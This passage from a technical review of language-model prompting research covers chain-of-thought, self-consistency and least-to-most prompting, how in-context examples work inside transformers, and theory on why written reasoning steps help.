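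The results below are for the largest instruction-tuned GPT-3 that Wei and colleagues had used, in percent.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

On these problems, a single general sentence improved accuracy far more than eight solved examples without reasoning. Good examples with written reasoning worked even better, but they had to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues used common-sense questions with written reasoning as examples for MultiArith problems, accuracy was only 27.0%, much lower than with the single sentence and no examples.

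The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. Reynolds and McDonell had already suggested asking a model to split a problem into steps, but they hadn't measured the effect across tasks. Their phrase scored 72.2% on MultiArith, while "First," alone scored 77.3% and "Let's think" scored 57.5%. Accuracy rises only if the phrase makes the model reason. Sentences unrelated to reasoning scored no higher than the bare question's 17.7%. A remark about a good restaurant nearby scored 17.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%.

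Some of the reported gains come from the format of the answer. On StrategyQA, the plain prompt scored 12.7% and "Let's think step by step" scored 54.8%. But the plain prompt scored 54.3%, without any reasoning, when Kojima and colleagues ended it with "The answer is" instead of their usual closing phrase. The maths gains remained after the same change, with reasoning raising GSM8K accuracy from 12.5% to 40.5%. On CommonsenseQA, reasoning lowered accuracy by a few points, partly because the model sometimes gave reasons for several options without choosing one. In arithmetic, it sometimes reached the right answer, then continued and changed it to a wrong one.

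### Self-consistency

Both methods so far take a single chain of thought, written at a temperature of zero, and a mistake anywhere in it can spoil the answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced the single chain with a vote:

1. Give the model a chain-of-thought prompt.
2. Sample m outputs at a higher temperature (0.5 or 0.7 in their experiments), so that the chains differ.
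3. Take the final answer from each output and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

In symbols, with a_i for the answer of the i-th output:

chosen answer = argmax over a of Σ 1(a_i = a), summed from i = 1 to m

The term 1(a_i = a) is 1 if output i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a.

Henry's bike trip shows why this can help. At temperature zero, PaLM subtracted the first 20 miles from 60, overlooked the second stop and answered 40. Suppose that five sampled chains end as follows:

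| Sample | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 − 20 − 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 60 − 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 − 15 = 45, then 45 − 20 | 25 |
| 4 | 60 − 15 | 45 |
| 5 | 60 − 20 − 15 | 25 |

The answer 25 gets three votes, and 40 and 45 get one each, so the method returns 25. Samples 1 and 3 reach it by different routes, and the two faulty chains make different mistakes. The right answer can win without a majority, even when the model is right only 30% of the time, if the wrong answers are scattered. But if the most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to choose it.

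With 40 samples per problem, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, and Codex's from 60.1% to 78.0%. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the improvement, and 40 chains take about 40 times as much computation to generate as one. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for its chain didn't help. With raw probabilities, PaLM scored only 59.9% on GSM8K. With probabilities adjusted for the length of the chain, it scored 74.1%, about the same as with the plain vote, because the adjusted values were nearly equal for right and wrong chains. Agreement between the chains was more informative. Answers were more often correct when most chains agreed, so a split vote is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

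Wang and colleagues also tried putting the prompt's examples in 40 different orders and voting over the results. LaMDA scored 19.2% on GSM8K this way, compared with 27.7% using 40 samples from one prompt.

Voting works only when a program can compare the answers, such as numbers or letters. Two correct Verilog modules rarely match character for character, so counting identical outputs would be of little use to an engineer. Wang and colleagues thought the method could extend to longer outputs if there were a good way to judge whether two outputs agree.

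### Least-to-most prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting often failed on problems harder than its examples. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with a two-stage method. First, the model breaks the problem into smaller ones, guided by a few examples. Then it solves these in order, ending with the original problem, and each new prompt includes the earlier questions and their answers.

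In one toy task, the model has to join the last letters of the words in a list, so "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". Least-to-most prompting breaks the list into "think", "think, machine" and the full list. When the model reaches the full list, its prompt already contains "ke", so it only has to add "g". With chain-of-thought prompting, the model works through each list from scratch. Given two examples, one of two words and one of three, Codex got 84.2% of four-word lists right with chain-of-thought prompting and 94.0% with least-to-most. On twelve-word lists, the scores were 31.8% and 74.0%. Using eight examples instead of two raised the chain-of-thought score on twelve-word lists only to 38.4%.

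The main result came from SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands into actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In the hardest version, the test commands need longer action sequences than any in the training data. Codex solved 16.2% of these with chain-of-thought prompting and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. Specialised systems had also solved SCAN, but they trained on more than 15,000 examples. Least-to-most prompting used 8 examples to show how to split a command and 14 to show how to translate the parts.

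SCAN suits least-to-most prompting unusually well because its commands come from a small artificial language, and the 14 examples were meant to cover all of its rules. Ordinary maths problems have no such fixed rules for splitting them into parts. On GSM8K, least-to-most prompting scored 62.4% overall, against 60.9% for chain-of-thought prompting, although the gap widened to six points on problems that need at least five steps. Codex could solve almost all the problems it had missed once a person supplied the decomposition, so the main difficulty was finding the right one. Examples that teach a model to split maths problems don't carry over to common-sense questions, and each new field needs its own examples.

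### How large the model had to be

At the end of 2022, the common view was that writing out reasoning steps helps only very large models. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models tended to write fluent but illogical steps or fail to reach an answer, and many scored lower than they did with ordinary few-shot prompts. Kojima and colleagues saw the same pattern with prompts that contained no examples.

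The evidence that the gain appears only above a certain model size was weaker than the evidence for the gain itself. Chain-of-thought prompting already tripled PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K at 62 billion parameters. The GPT-3 models differed in more than size, because the largest had been fine-tuned on newer data than the smaller ones. Wang and colleagues gave the same chain-of-thought prompt to two versions of Codex, both of which they list at 175 billion parameters. The older version solved 14.6% of GSM8K and the newer one 60.1%, so training must have mattered a lot too. Much smaller models trained on reasoning have since shown the gain as well.

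## 2021-2026: What the examples do inside the model

By 2022, researchers knew that examples in a prompt can help a great deal, but not whether a model learns a task from them or, as Reynolds and McDonell had argued, only recognises one it already knows. One way to find out is to give the examples wrong labels. This should ruin the model's answers if it learns the task from the examples, but matter little if it only recognises the task.

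### Random and flipped labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the label of every example with one drawn at random. They tested six language models, ranging from 774 million to 175 billion parameters (GPT-3), on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples per prompt. Random labels lowered scores by at most about five points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, so the examples still provided most of their benefit.

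Other changes did more damage. Replacing the input sentences with unrelated text usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels directly. Showing only inputs or only labels worked about as badly as showing no examples. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how the two are laid out together.

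Some results were exceptions to the averages. On one dataset of financial sentences, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by nearly 14 points. A random label in a two-label task is also right half the time, so the examples never followed a consistent wrong rule.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested a consistent wrong rule. They swapped the two labels in every example, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative", and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the examples keeps its accuracy, while one that follows them falls far below 50%. Averaged over six tasks, OpenAI's instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every one of its original answers would have given 9.7%. The accuracy of small models barely changed, and that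 of the largest original GPT-3 model dropped only to chance.

The same team replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", which a model can use correctly only by learning from the examples what they stand for. Small models lost a lot of accuracy, while large ones lost very little. On two of the harder tasks, early versions of Codex scored about 50% and a later version scored over 80%.

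The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A model can use both the meaning of the label words and the pairing of inputs with labels in the prompt. Random labels give it no usable pairing, so it relies on the meaning of the words. Flipped labels contradict that meaning, and whether the model follows them depends on the model. Both teams tested the original GPT-3, and both had difficulty getting it to answer against the meaning of the words. The models that did follow flipped labels were newer ones that Min and colleagues had not tested. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2023) concludes from theory that smaller models are more robust to noise in the prompt than larger ones, which is compatible with these results.

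Training matters as well as size. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. Its instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance, although they handled arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" better than PaLM did. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) restored much of the lost ability to follow flipped labels by fine-tuning models on examples with arbitrary labels. Recent small models still follow flipped labels only partly. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Krishna Kumar gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B eight film reviews as examples. It scored 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones, so the flipped examples cancelled its usual behaviour without reversing it.

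### Examples as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had proposed a formal version of the recognition view. During training, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading in order to predict the next word. A few-shot prompt sets it the same problem, and each example is a piece of evidence about which task the prompt contains:

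p(answer | prompt) = Σ over tasks of p(answer | task, new input) × p(task | prompt)

Take a prompt whose lines read "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". Suppose that a model has only two candidate tasks, giving a person's nationality or giving their occupation, and that text about people more often continues with the occupation. The starting probabilities are then, say, 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose also that each example has a probability of 0.6 under the nationality task and 0.1 under the occupation task. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by these numbers and rescales the results to add up to one:

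| Examples | Nationality | Occupation | Probability that the task is nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.06 × 0.6 = 0.036 | 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.036 × 0.6 = 0.0216 | 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.0009 | 0.96 |

If "Polish" has a probability of 0.9 under the first task and 0.05 under the second, two examples raise its overall probability from 0.135 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. The model's weights don't change, and it learns nothing new about nationalities.

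Xie and colleagues proved that a model which predicts its training text perfectly will behave this way if the tasks differ enough and the text comes from a mixture of simple random generators. They also showed that longer examples help, because the inputs are evidence about the task too. This would explain why random labels do so little harm, since the inputs still indicate the right task.

The experiments used artificial text built from five "concepts", and transformers of up to 115 million parameters. The models learned from examples, and their accuracy depended on the order of the examples, as GPT-3's had. But they failed on concepts outside those five. The theory covers only tasks from the model's training, so on its own it doesn't explain how a model can use "foo" and "bar" correctly.

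### When a model recalls a task and when it infers a new one

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on artificial tasks and found two strategies, memorising and generalising. In one task, the model had to predict the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. A memorising model infers which of its training urns the balls are probably coming from, while a generalising model uses only the balls drawn so far.

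The memorising and generalising strategies can give quite different answers. Suppose that training contained only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and that the model sees three red balls and one blue. The first urn is 81 times as likely as the second to have produced them, so the memorising strategy gives a 0.89 chance of another red ball. The generalising strategy treats all proportions as equally likely at the start and gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67. Memorising works better for the two training urns and generalising for new ones.

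Models memorised their training tasks when there were few of them and generalised when there were many. With a middling number of tasks, a model first generalised and then, after longer training, switched to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which memorising predicts the training data better but is more complex, and its complexity grows with the number of tasks. A formula with three fitted constants predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. The same pattern appeared in linear regression and in a simple classification task.

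These are toy models, and none was trained on ordinary text. By analogy, a language model would probably recall a common task, like judging reviews, and infer an arbitrary one, like sorting reviews into "foo" and "bar". The experiments with changed labels are consistent with this but don't prove it.

### Induction heads and task vectors

Bayes' rule describes a model's answers, but not how the network computes them. The computation has to go through attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. At the current position, a head forms a query and compares it with a key at each earlier position. It turns these comparisons into weights that add up to one, then uses them to output a weighted average of the values at the earlier positions.

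Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified a pair of heads that copies repeated patterns. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again:

1. A head in an early layer has marked each token with the token before it, so "Lovelace" carries the mark "after Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer looks for tokens with the mark "after Ada".
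3. It finds "Lovelace" and copies it, which makes "Lovelace" the likely next token.

The second head is the induction head. It works for any pair of tokens, even two that never occurred together in training. But it matches exact tokens, and a new review in a few-shot prompt normally differs from all the earlier ones.

Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2023) found that the model does something closer to recognizing the task. In their experiments, a few attention heads carried a compact description of the task to the position where the model answers. Hendel's team called this description a task vector, and Todd's team called it a function vector.

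Both mechanisms can arise in the same network. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of ten symbols, in which each symbol sets fixed probabilities for the next. Each set of probabilities is a separate task. When trained on many tasks, the network formed an induction head that looked up what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. This let it handle tasks it had never seen. When trained on few tasks, it condensed the sequence into a task vector, which later layers used to retrieve probabilities stored in the weights. This gives a mechanism for each of the two strategies Wurgaft and colleagues describe, though again only in a toy model.

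### Gradient descent without changing the weights

Von Oswald and colleagues (2022) suggested a different mechanism in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. The team showed that attention can have the same effect on the output while the weights stay fixed.

The simplest case is fitting a line y = wx to a few examples. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ, where η is the step size. The prediction for a new input x is then:

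wx = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

A simplified attention head also computes the right-hand side if its query is the new input, its keys are the examples' inputs and its values are the examples' outputs. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, gradient descent sets w to 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and predicts 6 for x = 3. The head computes 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6.

The equivalence is exact only for attention without the step that makes the weights add up to one, and for tasks as simple as linear regression. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove a similar link to kernel ridge regression, a standard statistical method, but they too assume squared error and fixed features. These results show what a transformer could compute from its examples, but leave open what a language model does with a prompt in English.

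### A lookup table inside the prompt

The most detailed answer for real language models comes from Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied three base models with three to four billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on prompts like this one:

```
The train was late and filthy -> bar
We laughed all evening -> foo
My room smelled of smoke -> bar
The garden was in full bloom -> foo
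I would happily go again ->
```

In their account, the model turns the examples into a small table and looks up the answer:

1. At each label, about twenty heads in the middle layers write down the class of the sentence before it, such as "pleasant". This is the entry's key. Its value is the label itself, "foo".
2. At the final arrow, other heads work out the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare that class with the keys and copy the labels that match. They work like induction heads, but match on meaning instead of exact tokens.
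4. About two dozen "brake" heads push against the label that came last.

Gao and Gao tested each step by changing one part of the network and measuring the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 2 means the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one. They knocked out a head by replacing its output with its average over many prompts. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B.

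| Change | Effect on margin | Control | Effect of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give one example a sentence of the other class | −2.87 | A different sentence of the same class | +0.08 |
| Knock out 20 readers | −0.74 | Knock out 20 random heads | +0.02 |
| Knock out 24 brakes | +1.39 | Knock out 24 random heads | +0.22 |

Two further tests separated the role of the keys from that of the values. When the team swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, the values at the label tokens in the upper layers accounted for 86% of the effect. When they changed a sentence but kept its label, the keys in those layers accounted for 2.35 of the 2.87 points. No single reader head decides the answer alone, since removing the most important one made a difference of only 0.09.

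Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured labels near the end of the prompt. The readers in Qwen3-4B have the same bias, and without the brakes the model favours whichever label came last.

The readers also need a signal that there is something to copy. This signal comes from heads in the early layers, which detect whether any label has occurred twice. When no label is repeated, the readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, where there is no label to copy. With one example per class, the model found the right label only about 20% of the time, compared with 60 to 80% with two and 96% with six. Gao and Gao also trained a tiny transformer from scratch, and it developed this kind of signal only when its training penalized copying from prompts without repeated labels.

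Because the lookup is ordinary attention, a short formula should give the share of a reader's attention that falls on matching labels:

share = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + c)

Here N is the number of examples, n is the number whose class matches the new sentence, L is the head's preference for matching labels, and c stands for the rest of the prompt. With L and c fitted to twelve-example prompts, the formula was accurate to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B. It also worked fairly well on prompts with one example per class, but failed on prompts with eighteen examples, where the typical error was 0.15. Each head's total attention to matching labels is roughly fixed, so extra examples only divide it further.

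To test whether the named parts are enough, the team switched off all other heads at the final position. With 79 heads left on, about 60% of the margin remained. With 189 left on, the model did better than the intact one, because many of the heads switched off had been reducing the margin. This tests only the lookup, since the complete network built the table.

The table can hold only distinctions the model already makes. Rules such as whether a word has an even number of letters never produced usable keys, no matter how many examples the prompt contained. When Gao and Gao wrote the keys in by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. The model therefore learns from the prompt which label goes with which class, but it must already be able to recognise the classes. Gao and Gao found nothing in these models that resembled gradient descent.

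The same method shows why larger models follow flipped labels. Gao and Gao compared prompts with natural labels, such as "animal" and "food", with prompts that swapped them. This let them split the margin into a part that follows the examples and a part that follows the words' meaning. The second part adds to the first when the labels are natural and subtracts from it when they are flipped.

| Qwen3 base model | Follows the examples | Follows the words | Margin with flipped labels |
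|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

Models of all four sizes have readers, brakes and the repetition signal. The ability that Jerry Wei and colleagues saw only in large models therefore does not require a new component, at least in this family. Both parts grow with size, but the pull of the examples grows faster. In the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model, both were about two and a half times as strong as in the base version, and their ratio hardly changed.

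The account covers short sentences, mostly with two possible labels, and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Nobody has traced a comparable circuit for a prompt that asks for a page of code.

### Hundreds of examples

Models that accept long prompts can take in far more than twelve examples, which Agarwal and colleagues (2024) call many-shot in-context learning. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* found that using 1,000 examples instead of 10 improved results by as much as 50.8 points on one dataset. Its datasets have up to 151 possible labels, so ten examples can't show them all.

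The paper also tested whether the model combines the examples into a general rule or looks up the relevant ones. Accuracy stayed nearly the same when each example could attend only to nearby examples and only the final question could attend to all of them, which favours the lookup explanation. Neighbouring examples still matter, since grouping more than 1,000 examples by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points on the dataset with the most labels.

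Many-shot prompting usually did better than LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, when both used the same modest amount of data. Full fine-tuning on many more examples than fit in a prompt gave the best results on most datasets. Two much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, also improved with more examples but levelled off early, and part of their gain came from no longer outputting labels that didn't exist.

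Adding examples helps less reliably when the task takes several steps. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), the accuracy of Gemini models on algebra problems levelled off at around 10 examples and mostly fell beyond 50. A longer prompt can itself lower accuracy. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) describes a case where replacing random examples with much longer retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using fewer retrieved examples, to keep the prompt within its original length, brought accuracy back to about 68%.

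According to *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), adding many examples with written reasoning gives unstable results in ordinary models and mainly helps reasoning models. Choosing examples by similarity also stops working when they include reasoning, because two questions that look alike may need different steps to solve.

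## 2022-2025: When and why written steps help

Wei and colleagues had shown that written steps help only if they come before the answer, and that a row of dots can't replace them, but they hadn't shown why. One explanation researchers have since developed is that a transformer can do only a limited amount of work in sequence before it has to write its next token, so writing more tokens lets it do more. Another is that a model can connect two facts that never appeared together in its training data if it first writes down a third that links them.

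### Steps as extra computation

A transformer works on all its input tokens at once, layer by layer, so a model with 40 layers can do only 40 rounds of computation in sequence before it writes a token. This limit led Nye and colleagues to use scratchpads.

A small state machine shows how written steps get around it. Suppose it has five states, numbered 1 to 5, and reads one bit per clock cycle. On a 0 it moves to the next state, and from 5 back to 1. On a 1 it goes from state 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1, and in any other state it stays put. It starts in state 1 and reads ten bits:

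```
input   0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0
state   2 1 2 3 3 4 5 1 2 3
```

A model that writes out the second line needs only the previous state and the current bit for each entry. To give the final 3 directly, it has to combine all ten bits inside its layers. It can save time by working out what each pair of neighbouring bits does to every state, then each group of four, and so on. Ten bits take four rounds and a thousand bits take ten. A modern model has enough layers for that, but its number of layers is fixed and longer inputs need more rounds. A plain counter is easier because its state depends only on how many pulses have arrived, not their order.

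Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate every finite-state machine on inputs of every length without intermediate tokens, but that a transformer of fixed size can if it may write roughly one token per input symbol. The negative result, which builds on their earlier work, assumes that the model's numbers have limited precision. It also relies on the widely believed conjecture that circuits of constant depth can't do everything that circuits of slowly growing depth can. The positive result assumes small changes to the standard transformer design and idealised attention heads, which divide their attention equally among the positions they select.

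The number of steps matters too. For an input of n tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal's results imply the following:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Problems that very shallow parallel circuits can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, with no known practical example |
| About n | Any finite-state machine |
| About n² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
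| Any fixed power of n | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For a thousand-token input, log n is about ten, so a ten-token chain adds almost nothing in the worst case.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a related result by having the model simulate a logic circuit. For each gate, the model looks up the inputs among the earlier tokens and writes the output as the next token. A chain of T tokens can therefore evaluate a circuit of T gates, although the construction needs different weights for each input length. This also explains why the dots failed, since a dot does not record a gate's output for later tokens to use.

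Li and colleagues tested whether models can learn such procedures by training small transformers from scratch to combine a series of reorderings of five items, a general version of the state machine above. Models that answered directly were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing, while those that wrote the intermediate orderings solved the task with only a few layers. A control group received the same intermediate results as extra training labels but didn't write them before answering, and did much worse on long inputs. The benefit therefore didn't come only from the extra information in training, which agrees with Nye and colleagues' scratchpad results.

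*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found the same contrast on more familiar problems, including arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. Three-layer transformers that wrote out their steps were almost perfect on every task, even when a solution ran to about 500 tokens. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with five layers. On arithmetic, the step-by-step models stayed above 95% accuracy even when 30% of their training solutions lacked a step and contained a wrong token.

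These models were small, and researchers trained them on one task with a million examples. The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training on ordinary text will find them. They also don't explain why a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" triggers the process, a gap that Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

### Steps as links between facts

Extra computation can't be the whole explanation, because steps also help with questions that need little computation. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's pages on countries name the capital and its pages on cities describe the climate, but a country's page rarely mentions the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two associations it has seen often instead of one it has hardly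 seen.

In terms of probability, the model gets from A to C through an intermediate fact B:

P(C | A) = Σ over B of P(C | B) × P(B | A)

This holds if A affects C only through B. Suppose B has a probability of 0.9 when A is true, and C has a probability of 0.9 with B and 0.1 without it. The true value of P(C | A) is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model trained without examples of A and C together might estimate 0.5. Even if it has learned the two links as 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, going through B gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is much closer to the true value. Prystawski and colleagues proved that this advantage exists when the facts form a single chain, the training data contains only neighbouring pairs, and training pulls all estimates somewhat towards an even guess.

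They then tested the idea on networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, in which some variables influence others. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on a million samples from each of ten networks. Each sample showed only a cluster of closely connected variables, and certain strongly related pairs never appeared in the same sample. At test time, the model had to estimate one variable in such a pair from the other.

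Writing intermediate variables first made the estimates much more accurate, and the model usually chose useful variables by itself. Irrelevant variables didn't help. Written steps also brought no substantial gain when the training samples showed nearly all the variables at once, or when the variables were clustered without regard to which ones influenced each other. For related pairs that had appeared together in training, direct answers were already almost perfect. A model trained on complete data, including the test pairs, needed more than three times as much training to reach the same accuracy with direct answers as a model that used local data and written steps.

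The experiment isolates a cause that nobody could isolate in a model trained on the web, but the world it models is very simple. The model also chooses its own steps, so the result applies more to "Let's think step by step" than to prompts with worked examples.

### Examples with invalid reasoning

If the benefit comes from the steps that the model writes, the steps in the prompt may not have to be correct. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested this by putting invalid reasoning in every example. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid solution subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, and then also reaches 39 by subtracting 6, a number that appears nowhere in the problem.

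The team ran OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining facts. The Bamboogle scores measure overlap with the right answer.

| Reasoning in the examples | GSM8K (% correct) | Bamboogle (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid but on topic | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Right pieces in the wrong order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
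| About a different problem | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Examples with invalid steps kept most of the gain. When the model answered correctly, its own steps were nearly always valid, unlike those in the examples. Examples about a different problem hurt performance the most, and in most of the outputs the team inspected, the model's own reasoning was also off topic. The examples seem mainly to show that an answer should start with ordered, relevant steps, much as examples with random labels still show what a classification task looks like.

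Prompts with valid reasoning still scored nine points higher on GSM8K than prompts with invalid reasoning. How well invalid reasoning works also depends on the model already knowing how to do the task. None of the changes had much effect on Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on written reasoning for both kinds of question.

Worked examples now hinder some later models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths. It solved 83.8% of GSM8K when given only the question, but at most 74.2% with worked examples from the dataset. With examples it had written itself, it reached 83.6%, so the loss came mostly from adapting to an unfamiliar style and format. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, still benefited from prompting, scoring 67.3% with the question alone, 80.3%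 with the best set of dataset examples and 81.4% with "Let's think step by step".

### Which tasks benefit

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, found that a chain of thought helped mainly with symbolic tasks, maths and logic, although many people by then assumed it would help with almost any task that involved reasoning. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. On average, a chain of thought added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

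Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Written steps raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K but made little or no difference on common-sense and reading questions. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

Two exceptions were StrategyQA, where 10 of the 14 models improved significantly, and a set of puzzles that includes murder mysteries, where 6 did. Both datasets were designed to require several steps.

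Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counts 48 people and Kelly says this is 20% too many. The plan could be the line `people = 48 / 1.2`, and carrying it out means doing the division. The models wrote plans as Python programs for maths and as formulas for logic. Then they answered straight away, worked through the plan in writing, or passed it to a Python interpreter or logic solver. Working through the plan usually accounted for more of the gain than having one, and the external tools did better still in most settings.

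This fits the computational explanation, because written steps helped most where a model had to keep track of intermediate values. Other questions may still benefit from deliberation. The study tested models from 2024 or earlier, mostly with prompts alone, and Sprague and colleagues expected more from models trained to reason. It also included few tasks with long outputs and none in hardware design. If the pattern holds for hardware design, written steps should help most when a task requires tracing signals or states, though a simulator should do that tracing more reliably.

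### Planning and unfamiliar problems

Planning also takes many steps, but early results were poor. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The prompts contained two solved examples. Some prompts included no reasoning, and others included reasoning written for a wider or narrower class of puzzles. Adding the reasoning made a meaningful difference only for the narrowest classes. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem.

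*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) attributes such failures partly to the fact that a chain runs in one direction, while a planner often has to abandon a path and go back. The models also lost track of where the blocks were, and imitated the style of the examples without reaching a correct plan. Even a small error rate can spoil a long chain. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself will complete 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The theorems about written steps assume that every step is correct, so they do not account for this problem.

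Newer models have since surpassed all three that *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* tested. Its results show that two examples could teach those models little about planning, but they don't set a limit on what written reasoning can do. Least-to-most prompting had already succeeded on SCAN commands longer than the examples in its prompt, although the prompt covered nearly all the rules of that small language.

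*CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint* (2025) argues that asking for steps makes a model imitate the form of reasoning in its training text, so chain-of-thought prompting should become unreliable on unfamiliar problems. The argument is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiment that would settle it.

Two of the experiments above count against a strong version of this claim. Feng and colleagues' model was trained on expressions with 1 to 15 operators and still did well on expressions with 16 to 18. The models in Prystawski and colleagues' study inferred relations between variables that had never appeared together in training. In both cases the steps were familiar and only their combination or number was new. The models were therefore doing more than copying whole solutions, but these results don't show that a model can invent a kind of step it has never seen.

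### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

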